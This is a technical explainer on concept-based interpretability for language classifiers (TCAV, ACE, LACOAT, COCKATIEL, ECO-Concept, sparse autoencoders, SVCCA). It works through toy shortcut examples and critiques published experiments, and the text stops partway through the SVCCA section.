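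We could also average the sensitivities themselves, which would give 1 for praise and 2 for sponsorship in model A. But these values depend on how the network scales its activations. If model A stored sponsorship as h2 = 10t with an output weight of 0.2, its predictions would be the same, but the sensitivity would be 0.2 instead of 2.

### What text adds to the procedure

Captum, a library of explanation methods, has a tutorial that applies TCAV to a small network for classifying film reviews, using "positive adjectives" as the concept. Each concept example is seven tokens long and contains phrases such as "so good" or "fantastic", with full stops filling the other positions. The adjectives appear in different positions so that the CAV doesn't depend on where they occur. For contrast, the tutorial uses five sets of random lines from poems, cut or padded to the same length. It trains a CAV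 for each contrast set at each of two layers. It then computes TCAV scores for three positive sentences, such as "We loved that show!", and three negative ones. Positive adjectives scored consistently high on the positive sentences and relatively low on the negative ones.

The procedure is easy to copy, but the result is weak evidence that the network responds to positive adjectives. The concept examples are mostly full stops, while the poems they are contrasted with are mostly ordinary words, so a linear classifier could separate the two groups by punctuation. Neutral adjectives among the same full stops would be a better contrast. The list of positive adjectives also includes "grotesque". Each score is computed from only three sentences, so it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

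Captum's t-test compares the concept's scores with those of the contrast sets instead of with 0.5. When a linear classifier separates two groups, the direction towards one is the reverse of the direction towards the other, so the two scores from each run add up to 1 unless a sensitivity is exactly zero. The test therefore counts five independent results as ten, which makes t larger by a factor of √2.

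This network accepts only seven tokens, so its activations always have the same size. A transformer computes an activation for every token, and texts differ in length. PAIR's *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial from a Google research group, uses the one activation in BERT that summarises the whole sentence. Marmello (2025), in *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models*, objects that this makes it hard to study relations between tokens, and tries three alternatives:

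- Truncating all texts to the length of the longest concept example can cut off the words that express the concept.
- Padding all texts to the maximum length keeps every word, but concept examples are usually short, so the information ends up in the first few positions.
- Averaging over tokens removes the dependence on position but may lose information. If a word changes only its own activation, it shifts the average of a 100-token text by a hundredth of that change.

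The choice of layer also matters. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to read from every layer of an image network, while objects became easier to read in later layers. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) cites work in which the same concept gave inconsistent directions at different layers. PAIR generally recommends the layer closest to the prediction.

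PAIR tested whether a BERT sentiment classifier responds to mentions of acting. The concept examples were the 28 sentences in the dataset that contained "acting", "actor" or "actress", and the score for the positive class was about 0.91. A similar test for "music" found no significant effect. If only a linear layer follows the activation, each CAV must score 0 or 1, so the 0.91 must be an average over CAVs. It would mean that about nine in ten CAVs pointed to the positive side, not that 91% of reviews respond to the concept.

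Finally, TCAV's user has to choose texts that don't express the concept. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, stress that a CAV can depend strongly on this rather arbitrary choice. Suppose our only example of sponsorship is "not good, sponsored", with activation (−1, 1). If we contrast it with "not good", the CAV is (0, 1), and model A scores 1.0. With "good" instead, the difference is (−2, 1), and model A's sensitivity is −2 + 2 = 0, so its score drops to 0. Schnoor and colleagues also showed on an image classifier that an attacker who manipulates the CAV can raise or lower the sensitivities of chosen classes.

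### When concepts occur together

Suppose we want to know whether model A favours documentaries, and every documentary review we collect also says "sponsored". If praise is equally common in the concept and random examples, the two sets differ only in h2, so the CAV for documentaries is (0, 1), which is the sponsorship vector. Model A ignores the word "documentary", yet its TCAV score for documentaries is 1.0. Repeated runs and a t-test can't reveal the mistake, because they change only the random examples.

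A small overlap can produce the same score. If "sponsored" occurs in 30% of the documentary reviews and 20% of the contrast reviews, the difference between the means is (0, 0.1). Scaling it to length 1 gives (0, 1) again, so the score is still 1.0.

Overlap can also make model B appear to use a shortcut. Sponsored reviews tend to be favourable, so we might collect only examples like "good, sponsored", with activation (1, 1). If we train the CAV to separate these from reviews that contain none of the three words, it points along (1, 1). Model B then scores 1.0 for sponsorship, although its output depends only on the praise and not on "sponsored".

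Researchers call this mixing of concept directions entanglement. PAIR addresses it by choosing contrast examples that share the unwanted property. If we compare "good, sponsored" with "good", the CAV becomes (0, 1) and model B's score drops to 0. Kim and colleagues use the term "relative CAV" for the result of comparing two concepts directly. They expect related concepts, such as brown and black hair, to have overlapping directions.

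PAIR uses "music" to illustrate the danger, since reviews that mention music might all happen to be glowing. The same could be true of "acting", because critics may mention actors mostly to praise them. To compare "actor" and "actress" more fairly, PAIR swapped one word for the other in the same sentences and trained a relative CAV on the two versions, but the result was not significant.

Sorting texts by how closely their activations match the CAV is a useful check. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, probably because the example photos of CEOs showed suits. With our documentary CAV, sponsored reviews of any kind would rank highest.

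### The experiment with planted captions

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they could estimate the right answer. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. They trained four networks on versions of the data with different shares of the captions replaced by random words. A network could classify a picture using the caption if all captions were correct, but had to use the rest of the picture if they were random.

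The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions to estimate what it relied on. They made one CAV from ordinary pictures of each class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. For cabs, both the accuracy without captions and the TCAV scores indicated that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, the TCAV score for the picture and the accuracy without captions both rose as captions became less reliable.

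The researchers also showed heatmaps of the same pictures to 50 people recruited online. They made the heatmaps by applying two gradient methods, one of them integrated gradients, to the networks trained with entirely correct and entirely random captions. Each person saw four pictures at a time with their heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

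The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can track what a network uses, but the ground truth is approximate. A network's accuracy without captions is only an indirect measure of how much it relies on them when they are present. The concepts were also unusually easy to separate. It is much harder to collect sponsored reviews that differ from other reviews only in being sponsored.

The 52% probably doesn't carry over to text, because people reading a pixel map must judge whether a patchy region is "the caption", while a word heatmap can highlight "sponsored" itself. The newsgroup experiment with LIME showed that people can use word scores to choose the better classifier. For a closer test on language, researchers could add "sponsored" to varying shares of the positive reviews in a dataset, train a classifier on each version, and compare TCAV scores and word heatmaps with the classifiers' accuracy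 on reviews without the word.

### Why scores change from run to run

Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N when the concept examples stay fixed and the number of random examples, N, grows. Their experiments confirmed this on images, tables and text, including a film-review classifier based on BERT and a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. But the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same in most settings. The researchers attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, since a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of that sensitivity.

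For example, suppose we test model B for sponsorship. Our concept examples are 50 sponsored reviews, half of them "good" and half "not good", and we compare them with random reviews in which praise and criticism are equally likely. The CAV should have no h1 component, but each random sample contains slightly more praise or slightly more criticism by chance, which gives the CAV a small one. This component is equally likely to be positive or negative, so apart from exact ties, model B's score for sponsorship is 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half. Larger samples shrink the h1 component, but both signs remain equally likely.

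Suppose 26 of the sponsored reviews say "good" and 24 say "not good", which makes their mean h1 0.04. With 50 random reviews per run, model B scores 1 in about 61% of runs, and with 10,000 it does so in nearly all of them. Over 500 runs, even 61% gives a t of about 5. Two extra favourable reviews are therefore enough to produce a highly significant finding that model B rewards sponsorship. The t-test doesn't catch this because it accounts for chance in the random examples but not in the concept examples.

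How one computes the CAV seems to matter less. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) compare PatternCAV, which is the difference between the two means we used above, with FastCAV, which subtracts the mean of all examples from the mean of the concept examples:

FastCAV = [n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)] · PatternCAV

Here n₁ is the number of random examples and n₂ the number of concept examples. The two vectors differ only in length, so they always give the same TCAV score. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, gives nearly the same direction when the two groups are the same size and the penalty is strong. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the difference between means gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computation.

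Researchers agree less on how to get stable scores. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among many runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. The α-TCAV paper argues that smaller samples make each CAV noisier. Under its assumptions, if the sensitivity computed from a single example has a standard deviation five times its true positive value, one CAV based on 100 examples gets the sign right 98% of the time. If those examples are split evenly among ten CAVs, each gets the sign right only 74% of the time. Averaging over the ten CAVs instead of using one barely reduces the standard deviation of the score, from 0.15 to 0.14, but lowers the expected score from 0.98 to 0.74.

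Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing the count of positive signs with a smooth score:

α-TCAV = average over the class of Φ(κ · S(x) / τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the standard deviation of S(x) caused by sampling the examples. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 0.5, 1 into 0.84 and 2 into 0.98. With κ = 1, each input contributes the estimated probability that its true sensitivity is positive. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average over s separate runs, and its variance is no larger than that average's. A very large κ gives ordinary TCAV.

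If sponsorship has no effect in model B, its sensitivity is 0 and α-TCAV gives 0.5 instead of the misleading 0. In the example with 26 favourable reviews, α-TCAV gives about 0.61 even with 10,000 random reviews, because Schnoor and colleagues also count the concept examples as a source of noise. That score fairly reflects the weak evidence. But α-TCAV can't correct systematic overlap. If every documentary review says "sponsored", model A's score for documentaries will still be close to 1.

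### Abusive posts, speaking tests and network attacks

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) described an early use of TCAV on language models in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*. They studied why classifiers that caught openly abusive posts missed subtler ones, by comparing the classifiers' sensitivity to explicit and implicit abuse. They then used the results to choose additional training examples that would improve the classifiers.

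In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) checked two systems that grade spoken English. One uses BERT to grade a transcript, and the other uses Whisper, a speech recognition model, to process the recording as well. A fair grader should respond to a speaker's proficiency but not to their gender or first language. The paper cites earlier work in which CAVs recovered a first-language bias that researchers had deliberately put into a simpler grader.

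Because a grade is a number and not a class, they replaced the TCAV score with

B = average over speakers of [1 − cos(CAV, gradient)]

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A value of 1 means that the concept has no effect on the grade. Values below 1 mean that it tends to raise the grade, and values above 1 that it tends to lower it. In model A, this formula gives 0.55 for praise and 0.11 for sponsorship, so it separates two concepts that both have a TCAV score of 1.0. Model B gets 1 for sponsorship, which correctly indicates no effect.

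The table gives some of the results. Each accuracy figure is the average of the CAV classifier's accuracy on speakers with the property and its accuracy on speakers without it, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Concept | Grader and layer | Accuracy | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A2 or higher | BERT, last hidden layer | 87.4% | 0.46 |
| First language Dutch | BERT, last hidden layer | 65.6% | 0.52 |
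| First language Dutch | Whisper, input to the grading layers | 88.5% | 0.96 |
| First language Gujarati | Whisper, input to the grading layers | 88.9% | 1.00 |
| Gender (female) | Whisper, input to the grading layers | 85.0% | 1.02 |

The CAV classifier could separate speakers by gender and first language most accurately in the Whisper grader, where these properties hardly influenced the grade. Dutch speakers were much harder to separate in the BERT grader, but the CAV for Dutch was closely aligned with higher grades. Human examiners also gave Dutch speakers 0.82 points more than other speakers on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. The CAV for Dutch may therefore largely be a CAV for good English, so its alignment with higher grades doesn't prove that the BERT grader favours Dutch speakers.

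The high accuracies for Whisper also call for caution, because Labroo and colleagues measured them on the same 1,657 speakers they used to train the CAV classifiers. This layer has 2,048 dimensions, and with more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any grouping, even a random one, unless regularisation prevents it. Accuracy on new speakers would show how much information the layer contains.

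They also tried learning the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. This made concepts easier to separate but reduced their measured influence. B for Dutch in the BERT grader rose from 0.52 to 0.92, close to the value that indicates no effect.

Marmello's thesis compares LIME, SHAP, TCAV and sparse autoencoders on two classifiers based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. One classifier identifies the programming language of a piece of code, and the other identifies types of attack in web traffic. For TCAV, Marmello defined concepts such as code comments, function declarations and IP addresses, repeated each test 30 times and required a p-value below 0.0001. For concepts that passed, Marmello calculated a sensitivity for each token so that people could check whether the highlighted tokens belonged to the concept.

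Marmello concludes that LIME and SHAP find keywords effectively, and that people can exploit them to change the model's predictions. The concept-based methods highlighted tokens with related meanings, which Marmello sees as a deeper insight into the model's reasoning. But the evidence for the keywords is more direct, because changing them changed the output. A group of related tokens can make an explanation plausible even if the model hardly uses the concept.

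### From sensitivity to use

The classifier that produces a CAV is a probe, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't prove that the model uses the concept. The directional derivative is better evidence because it measures how the output changes when the activations move along the CAV. But it only covers a tiny step, in a direction that may not match any change to a real text.

Like the gradients behind heatmaps, the derivative can be zero when a concept's effect has levelled off. If a model's score is the smaller of h2 and 0.5, TCAV gives 0 for sponsored reviews, even though removing "sponsored" would lower the score from 0.5 to 0. An intervention that sets h2 to zero would reveal this effect.

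Interventions on activations still depend on finding the right direction. If we erase the supposed documentary direction from model A, its scores for sponsored reviews fall, which seems to confirm that documentaries matter. We can catch this error by editing the text instead. Adding "documentary" to a review doesn't change model A's score.

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) provides edited texts of this kind for restaurant reviews. People rewrote each review to change one aspect of the meal, such as the food or the service, and others rated the sentiment of both versions. Running a classifier on the original and the rewritten review gives a direct estimate of the effect of that aspect:

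effect = f(rewritten review) − f(original review)

Researchers can then check whether a concept-based method such as TCAV correctly predicts these effects.

When we edit texts to test a model, we also have to specify which change we mean. In model A, adding "sponsored" raises the score by 2. Adding "good" to a review with none of the three words raises it by 1, but removing "not" from "not good" raises it by 2. Sponsorship therefore has twice the effect of praise in the first comparison and the same effect in the second. Neither the TCAV scores nor the gradient (1, 2) makes this difference clear.

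The edits must change only the concept being tested, though. Someone who rewrites a review to criticise the service may also make it longer or angrier, and the measured effect will then include the model's response to those changes. For some concepts, such as a speaker's first language, such edits are hard to make. TCAV can still suggest where to look in these cases, because it needs only separate examples with and without the concept.

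## Can ACE and its successors find a text model's concepts without labels?

TCAV can only test a concept that someone has thought of and collected examples for. If nobody suspects that model A rewards sponsored reviews, nobody will build a CAV for sponsorship. ACE, short for Automated Concept-based Explanation, searches the model's activations for candidate concepts and then uses TCAV to score them. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE as a method for image classifiers.

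### How ACE works on images

ACE explains one class at a time.

1. A program cuts 50 images of the class into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image. Large segments tend to contain whole objects, and small ones contain parts or textures.
2. The program brings each segment to the network's input size, with grey padding, and records its activation at a late layer.
3. K-means, a method that sorts points into groups around shared centres, forms 25 clusters. The program keeps the 40 segments nearest to each centre. It drops clusters that have few members or come from only a few images.
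4. Each remaining cluster serves as a set of concept examples, and TCAV computes its score for the class.

Ghorbani and colleagues require the resulting concepts to be meaningful, coherent and important. A concept is meaningful if an example of it means something on its own and different people see a similar meaning in that example. It is coherent if its examples resemble each other and differ from those of other concepts. It is important if the network needs it to predict the class correctly.

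"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" applied ACE to 100 classes of Inception-V3, a widely used image network. In the coherency test, 30 people saw six segments at a time and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled ones, a difference of about a third of a question out of 15. In the meaningfulness test, people described each concept in one word, and on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

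To test whether the concepts mattered to the network, Ghorbani and colleagues removed them from 1,000 new images. With the top five removed, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. They also pasted pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network recognised over 80% of these collages. This is good evidence that the clusters contained what the network used, although the altered images were unlike its training data.

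ACE also found a shortcut in how the model classified "basketball" images. The most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images the researchers inspected contained a jersey. But ACE can split one idea into several concepts, as it did with wavy, calm and shiny water. All these experiments used images, and Ghorbani and colleagues left text to future work.

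### Words, phrases or whole reviews?

A program can segment an image by its edges and colours, but with text, someone has to choose the unit. Models A and B show how much that choice matters. The table gives the hidden-layer activation for each piece of text when that piece is the model's only input.

| Piece of text | (h1, h2) |
|---|---|
| "the" | (0, 0) |
| "not" | (0, 0) |
| "good" | (1, 0) |
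| "sponsored" | (0, 1) |
| "not good" | (−1, 0) |
| "not good, sponsored" | (−1, 1) |

If we cluster single words, "not" ends up with "the" and other filler words, so ACE can't discover negation. Clustering phrases fixes this, because "not good" has its own activation. But if we cluster whole reviews, "Not good, sponsored" would be treated as a separate concept, because it belongs with neither the critical reviews nor the sponsored ones.

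With a transformer, one can instead run the whole text and cluster the activations of its tokens. Attention mixes context into each activation, so "not" before "good" can have a different activation from "not" before "expensive". This works for BERT, which reads in both directions. In a text generator, "not" receives no information from later words, so the combination can appear no earlier than "good".

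Clustering can't tell models A and B apart, since the two share a hidden layer. Only ACE's last step, the TCAV score, separates them.

Clusters of text also need names. People can often name a picture of a tyre at once, but fifty sentences may share a topic, a tone and a length, so it can be unclear which of these the name should describe. The methods below handle units, context and names in different ways.

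### LACOAT: the company a word keeps

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* that a word can play several roles. "Trump" can be a verb, a family name or part of a building's name, and a heatmap that highlights "trump" doesn't show which role the model detected. Their method, LACOAT, explains one prediction at a time.

1. It records the activations of words in the training texts, with up to 20 occurrences of each word. It also records the activation that summarises each whole text.
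2. Hierarchical clustering, which merges similar groups step by step, sorts these activations into 400 or 600 clusters, depending on the task. Each cluster is a "latent concept".
3. For a new text, integrated gradients finds the tokens that together have half of the total attribution.
4. A linear classifier assigns the activation of each of these tokens to a cluster.
5. ChatGPT receives the text and examples from the cluster and describes what they have in common.

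Step 4 introduces errors. On words and texts left out of its training, the linear classifier predicted the correct cluster in BERT's last layer 84% of the time for grammatical tagging and 68% of the time for sentiment. The correct cluster was among its top five predictions 99% of the time for tagging and 94% for sentiment.

Four people judged the plausibility of explanations for 50 texts. By majority vote, the cluster was relevant in 48 cases and helped people understand the prediction in 44. ChatGPT's description helped in only 17, made no difference in 29 and hindered understanding in 4.

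Yu and colleagues tested faithfulness by subtracting the average activation of the most relevant cluster from the summary activation in RoBERTa's last layer. For comparison, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

| Task | Predictions changed by removing the cluster | Changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comments | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Inference between sentences | 8.8% | 0.6% |

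The gap is large, but it doesn't show that the model used the specific idea in the cluster. In the same layer, 95% of the sentiment clusters consisted almost entirely of positive texts or almost entirely of negative ones. The average of a cluster about good acting probably has a large component for positive sentiment in general, so subtracting it would change predictions even if acting played no part. A random vector in a space with hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to that component. Subtracting the average of a different positive cluster, such as one about music, would be a stricter comparison.

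### COCKATIEL: a text as a mixture

Clustering assigns each activation to one group. In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) instead describe each activation as a weighted sum of several concepts. They analyze whole texts, sentences of at least six words, or clauses, and consider one or two words too unfocused to explain anything.

COCKATIEL puts the activations of many excerpts into a table H, with one row per excerpt, and looks for two smaller tables with

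H ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one excerpt. Neither table can contain negative numbers, so concepts can only add to each other. This technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, also requires non-negative activations, which Jourdan and colleagues ensured by adding a ReLU to the classifier.

In model A, h1 can be −1. We can split h1 into praise p, which is 1 for "good" without "not", and criticism q, which is 1 for "good" with "not". If t represents "sponsored", A's score is p − q + 2t. Factorising the activations (p, q, t) of all possible reviews into three concepts recovers praise, criticism and sponsorship. The review "not good, sponsored" then contains one unit of criticism and one of sponsorship, instead of forming its own category.

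COCKATIEL next measures each concept's importance. It multiplies the amounts in U by random factors, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the model. The total Sobol index of concept i is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when all the factors except that of concept i are fixed:

Sᵢ = E[Var(output | all other factors)] / Var(output)

In model A, for "not good, sponsored" and factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, criticism contributes a variance of 1/12 and sponsorship 4/12, so their indices are 0.2 and 0.8. In model B, the indices are 1 and 0. The index can therefore be used to detect the shortcut and measure its relative size, which a TCAV score can't do. But the index has no sign, so it doesn't show that criticism lowers the score.

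Finally, COCKATIEL deletes words and records how the amount of each concept changes. Deleting either "not" or "good" removes the criticism, but deleting "sponsored" does not. The explanation therefore marks "not good" as one unit, whereas integrated gradients gave "good" a 0. COCKATIEL would also distinguish model A from model C, which had the same heatmap but ignores "good". If C's hidden layer stores n and t, its critical concept depends only on "not".

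Jourdan and colleagues compared COCKATIEL's concepts with human ones on 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. The RoBERTa-based classifier had learned only to predict whether the overall rating was above 3. With 20 concepts, COCKATIEL located the four aspects with an average F1 of 47.0, against 40.9 for the best competing method. But for each aspect, the researchers picked the concept with the highest F1 on the same annotated reviews, so the result is somewhat optimistic. They point out that this test does not measure whether the concepts matter to the prediction.

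To test the ranking of concepts by Sobol index, Jourdan and colleagues removed concepts from film reviews in that order. The classifier's output fell faster than with a random order, and much faster than with the reverse order, so the ranking contains information about what the classifier uses. They named the concepts by hand, with names such as "boring/stupid movie", and acknowledge that other people might choose differently.

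### Are the concepts enough?

Ten important concepts may still leave out most of what a model does. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, raise this objection to both TCAV and ACE. They propose a completeness score:

completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

To get the first accuracy, they measure how strongly each part of an input matches each concept. A small network turns these numbers back into an activation, and the rest of the original model makes a prediction from it. In model A, whether a review says "sponsored" is alone enough to predict the verdict for seven of the eight word combinations. If the verdicts are also the correct labels, the completeness of sponsorship alone is (7/8 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 0.75, even though it leaves out praise and negation.

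Yeh and colleagues also search for concepts that make this completeness score high. On artificial images with five relevant shapes, people recognised all five from the examples this method found and three from ACE's. For film reviews, they applied it to ten-word stretches of text and a convolutional network with 90% accuracy. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, so they preserved an accuracy of nearly 89%.

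Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the completeness among the concepts, and call the result ConceptSHAP. The concept with phrases like "wasting my time" got 0.280, and one with milder complaints got 0.306. The researchers then added five phrases from one concept at a time to the end of every test review. The average predicted score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 with the harsh phrases and to 0.364 with the mild ones. The two favourable concepts raised it to 0.594 and 0.678. These edits show directly that the phrases affect the output. They also show that the concept with the highest ConceptSHAP value doesn't necessarily have the strongest effect.

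Completeness is weaker evidence that a model uses a concept. Suppose that model B ignores sponsorship and always classifies full reviews correctly, and that 80% of sponsored reviews are favourable and 80% of the others are not. The small network can learn to turn "sponsored" into the activation for praise, and B will then classify 80% of the reviews correctly. This gives sponsorship a completeness of 0.6.

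### ECO-Concept: building the concepts in

The methods so far explain a model that is already trained. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes how to train a classifier, ECO-Concept, that has to make its predictions through concepts. It adds 20 vectors to RoBERTa, one per concept, and learns them along with the task.

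For each token, the concepts compete for attention, so that only a few of them can claim it. Adding up a concept's attention over all the tokens gives its total activation tₘ. The final layer sees nothing else:

class score = Σ wₘtₘ

Training rewards concepts that pick out similar content in different texts and that differ from one another. A language model then checks whether people could understand them:

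1. GPT-4o reads ten texts in which a concept is strongly active and describes the concept.
2. GPT-4o-mini uses the description to highlight matching words in other texts.
3. Training penalises the difference between these highlights and the concept's actual attention, with a larger penalty for more important concepts.
4. The process repeats until the descriptions stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

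On seven datasets, ECO-Concept was as accurate as plain RoBERTa or slightly better. Between 60% and 85% of its concepts had a clear meaning. Sun and colleagues also asked people to pick the odd text out of four, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, and to predict the model's output with the help of its explanation.

| Method | Clear meaning, beer reviews | Odd one out, beer reviews | Output predicted, beer reviews | Output predicted, news topics |
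|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| ConceptSHAP | 35% | 48.3% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| COCKATIEL | 55% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 85% | 75.0% | 98.3% | 86.7% |

ECO-Concept scored between 70% and 90% on the odd-one-out task across the seven datasets, well above chance but below ACE's 99% on images. This suggests that text concepts are harder to recognise, although the two tests used different materials. People found COCKATIEL's concepts less clear than ECO-Concept's, but COCKATIEL predicts the output almost as well.

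The final layer of ECO-Concept is faithful by construction, because the class score is exactly the weighted sum of the concept activations. The earlier steps are not transparent. As with other attention weights, a high value for "excellent" may reflect something elsewhere in the sentence. The penalty also pushes the system towards concepts that GPT-4o can put into words, even if those words don't describe everything that activates the concepts. ECO-Concept is a new model, so it can't explain an existing chatbot.

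### Sparse autoencoders

For large language models, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) now do the job that ACE was meant to do for image classifiers. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, describe them as the leading tool for breaking a model's activations into interpretable parts, and cite work that applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. An SAE needs no class and no segments. It reads a layer's activation h for one token, computed in context, and rewrites it in two steps. A common version is

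a = ReLU(Eh + b)

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c

where E, b, c and the directions dᵢ are learned. Each number aᵢ is the activation of one feature. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while keeping most of the aᵢ at zero, so that each token activates only a few features out of a very large set.

An SAE trained on model A's hidden layer could learn the directions (1, 0) for praise, (−1, 0) for criticism and (0, 1) for sponsorship. These three features can fit in the layer's two numbers because praise and criticism never occur together. "Not good, sponsored" activates the criticism and sponsorship features at a strength of 1 each.

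An SAE for model B would be identical, but setting the sponsorship feature to zero would change only A's score.

People usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. When there are tens of thousands of features, a language model names them instead. Sun and colleagues describe the usual way to check these descriptions, which they adapted for ECO-Concept. A language model writes a description of the feature, then uses it to predict how strongly other texts will activate the feature. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is the feature's interpretability score. This tests whether the description fits the feature's activity, but not whether the feature affects the output.

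### Can attribution scores replace interventions?

Changing thousands of features one at a time takes a lot of computation, so it would help if an attribution method could predict the effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether one could, using GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), an SAE with 32,768 features at the model's seventh layer, and single sentences from film reviews.

They first trained two probes to predict a sentence's sentiment from the features active at its last token. A linear probe was right 76% of the time and a small neural network 74%. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input then divided each probe's score among the features. Next, they raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in

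logit("wonderful") − logit("awful")

This covered 116 features that were active in at least 5% of the sentences and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe. The table shows rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects. "Size" ignores the sign, and "direction" includes it.

| Probe and scores | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all three attribution methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
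| Linear, raw probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network, gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

*Significant after correction for multiple tests.*

The attribution scores weakly indicated which features had large effects, but not whether a feature made "wonderful" or "awful" more likely. Even the correlations with effect size are fragile, since no individual result remained significant after correction when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random sets of 20 features. The attribution methods agreed with each other (0.42 to 0.80 for the neural network) much better than with the interventions, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

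The failure on direction may have a simple cause, though. For a linear probe, the averaged SHAP score of feature j is

wⱼ · (average activation in the evaluated sentences − average activation in the background sentences)

Both groups of sentences were random samples from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly random. Multiplying by it destroys the information in the sign of wⱼ, which would explain why the raw weights did so much better on direction.

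Scores for individual sentences don't have this problem, because a single sentence can differ a lot from the average. They did better than the averaged scores on direction, but their correlation with the effects of switching off active features was only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. One likely reason is that the scores explain the probes, which may rely on features that have little effect on whether GPT-2 predicts "wonderful" or "awful".

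Xie and Al-Moubayed also made pairs of sentences that differed in a known way. When they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP ranked a feature whose activation had changed above a randomly chosen one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, SHAP did so 52% of the time, close to chance, although GPT-2's logits had moved in the expected direction in 77% of these pairs. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The experiment covers one small model, one layer and one task, so the figures may differ for current models, but it gives no reason to skip the interventions.

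### Good labels for the wrong thing

Suppose most sponsored reviews in a dataset are about headphones. The texts that activate the sponsorship feature most will then nearly all mention headphones, and anyone who reads them will label the feature "headphones". People would easily spot a review about kettles among them. A language model given the label would often correctly predict the feature's activation on other reviews from the dataset. Yet neither model A nor model B has any information about headphones.

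Language models can make such labels more convincing. Yu and colleagues found that when they told ChatGPT the classifier's predicted class, it described a connection between the text, the cluster and the class even when the prediction was wrong, so they withheld the prediction.

Editing the texts reveals the mistake, as it did with the documentary reviews. Replacing "kettle" with "headphones" doesn't activate the feature, but adding "sponsored" does.

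## What does SVCCA show about two layers or two models?

SVCCA (Singular Vector Canonical Correlation Analysis) measures how similar two sets of activations for the same texts are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two sets can come from two layers, two models, or one model at two points in its training. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the method in *SVCCA* (2017) and tested it mostly on image networks.

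### From activations to one score

Two networks trained from different random weights rarely store the same information in the same neurons, so a neuron in one may have no counterpart in the other even if the two layers being compared contain the same information overall. Raghu and colleagues therefore treat a neuron as the list of its activations on a set of texts, and a layer as all the lists that can be made by scaling and adding its neurons' lists. SVCCA measures how well two layers match in this sense.

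1. Run the same texts through both models and record the activations of the two layers. This gives two tables, X and Y, with one row per text and one column per neuron. The layers may have different widths.
2. Centre the activations by subtracting each column's mean.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to each table. It finds directions, each a mix of neurons, and ranks them by how much the activations vary along them. Keep the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance.
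4. Find the mix of X's directions and the mix of Y's directions that correlate most strongly across the texts. Their correlation is ρ₁. Then find the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and continue until the layer with fewer directions has none left. This step is canonical correlation analysis (CCA).
5. Average the r correlations: SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρᵣ) / r.

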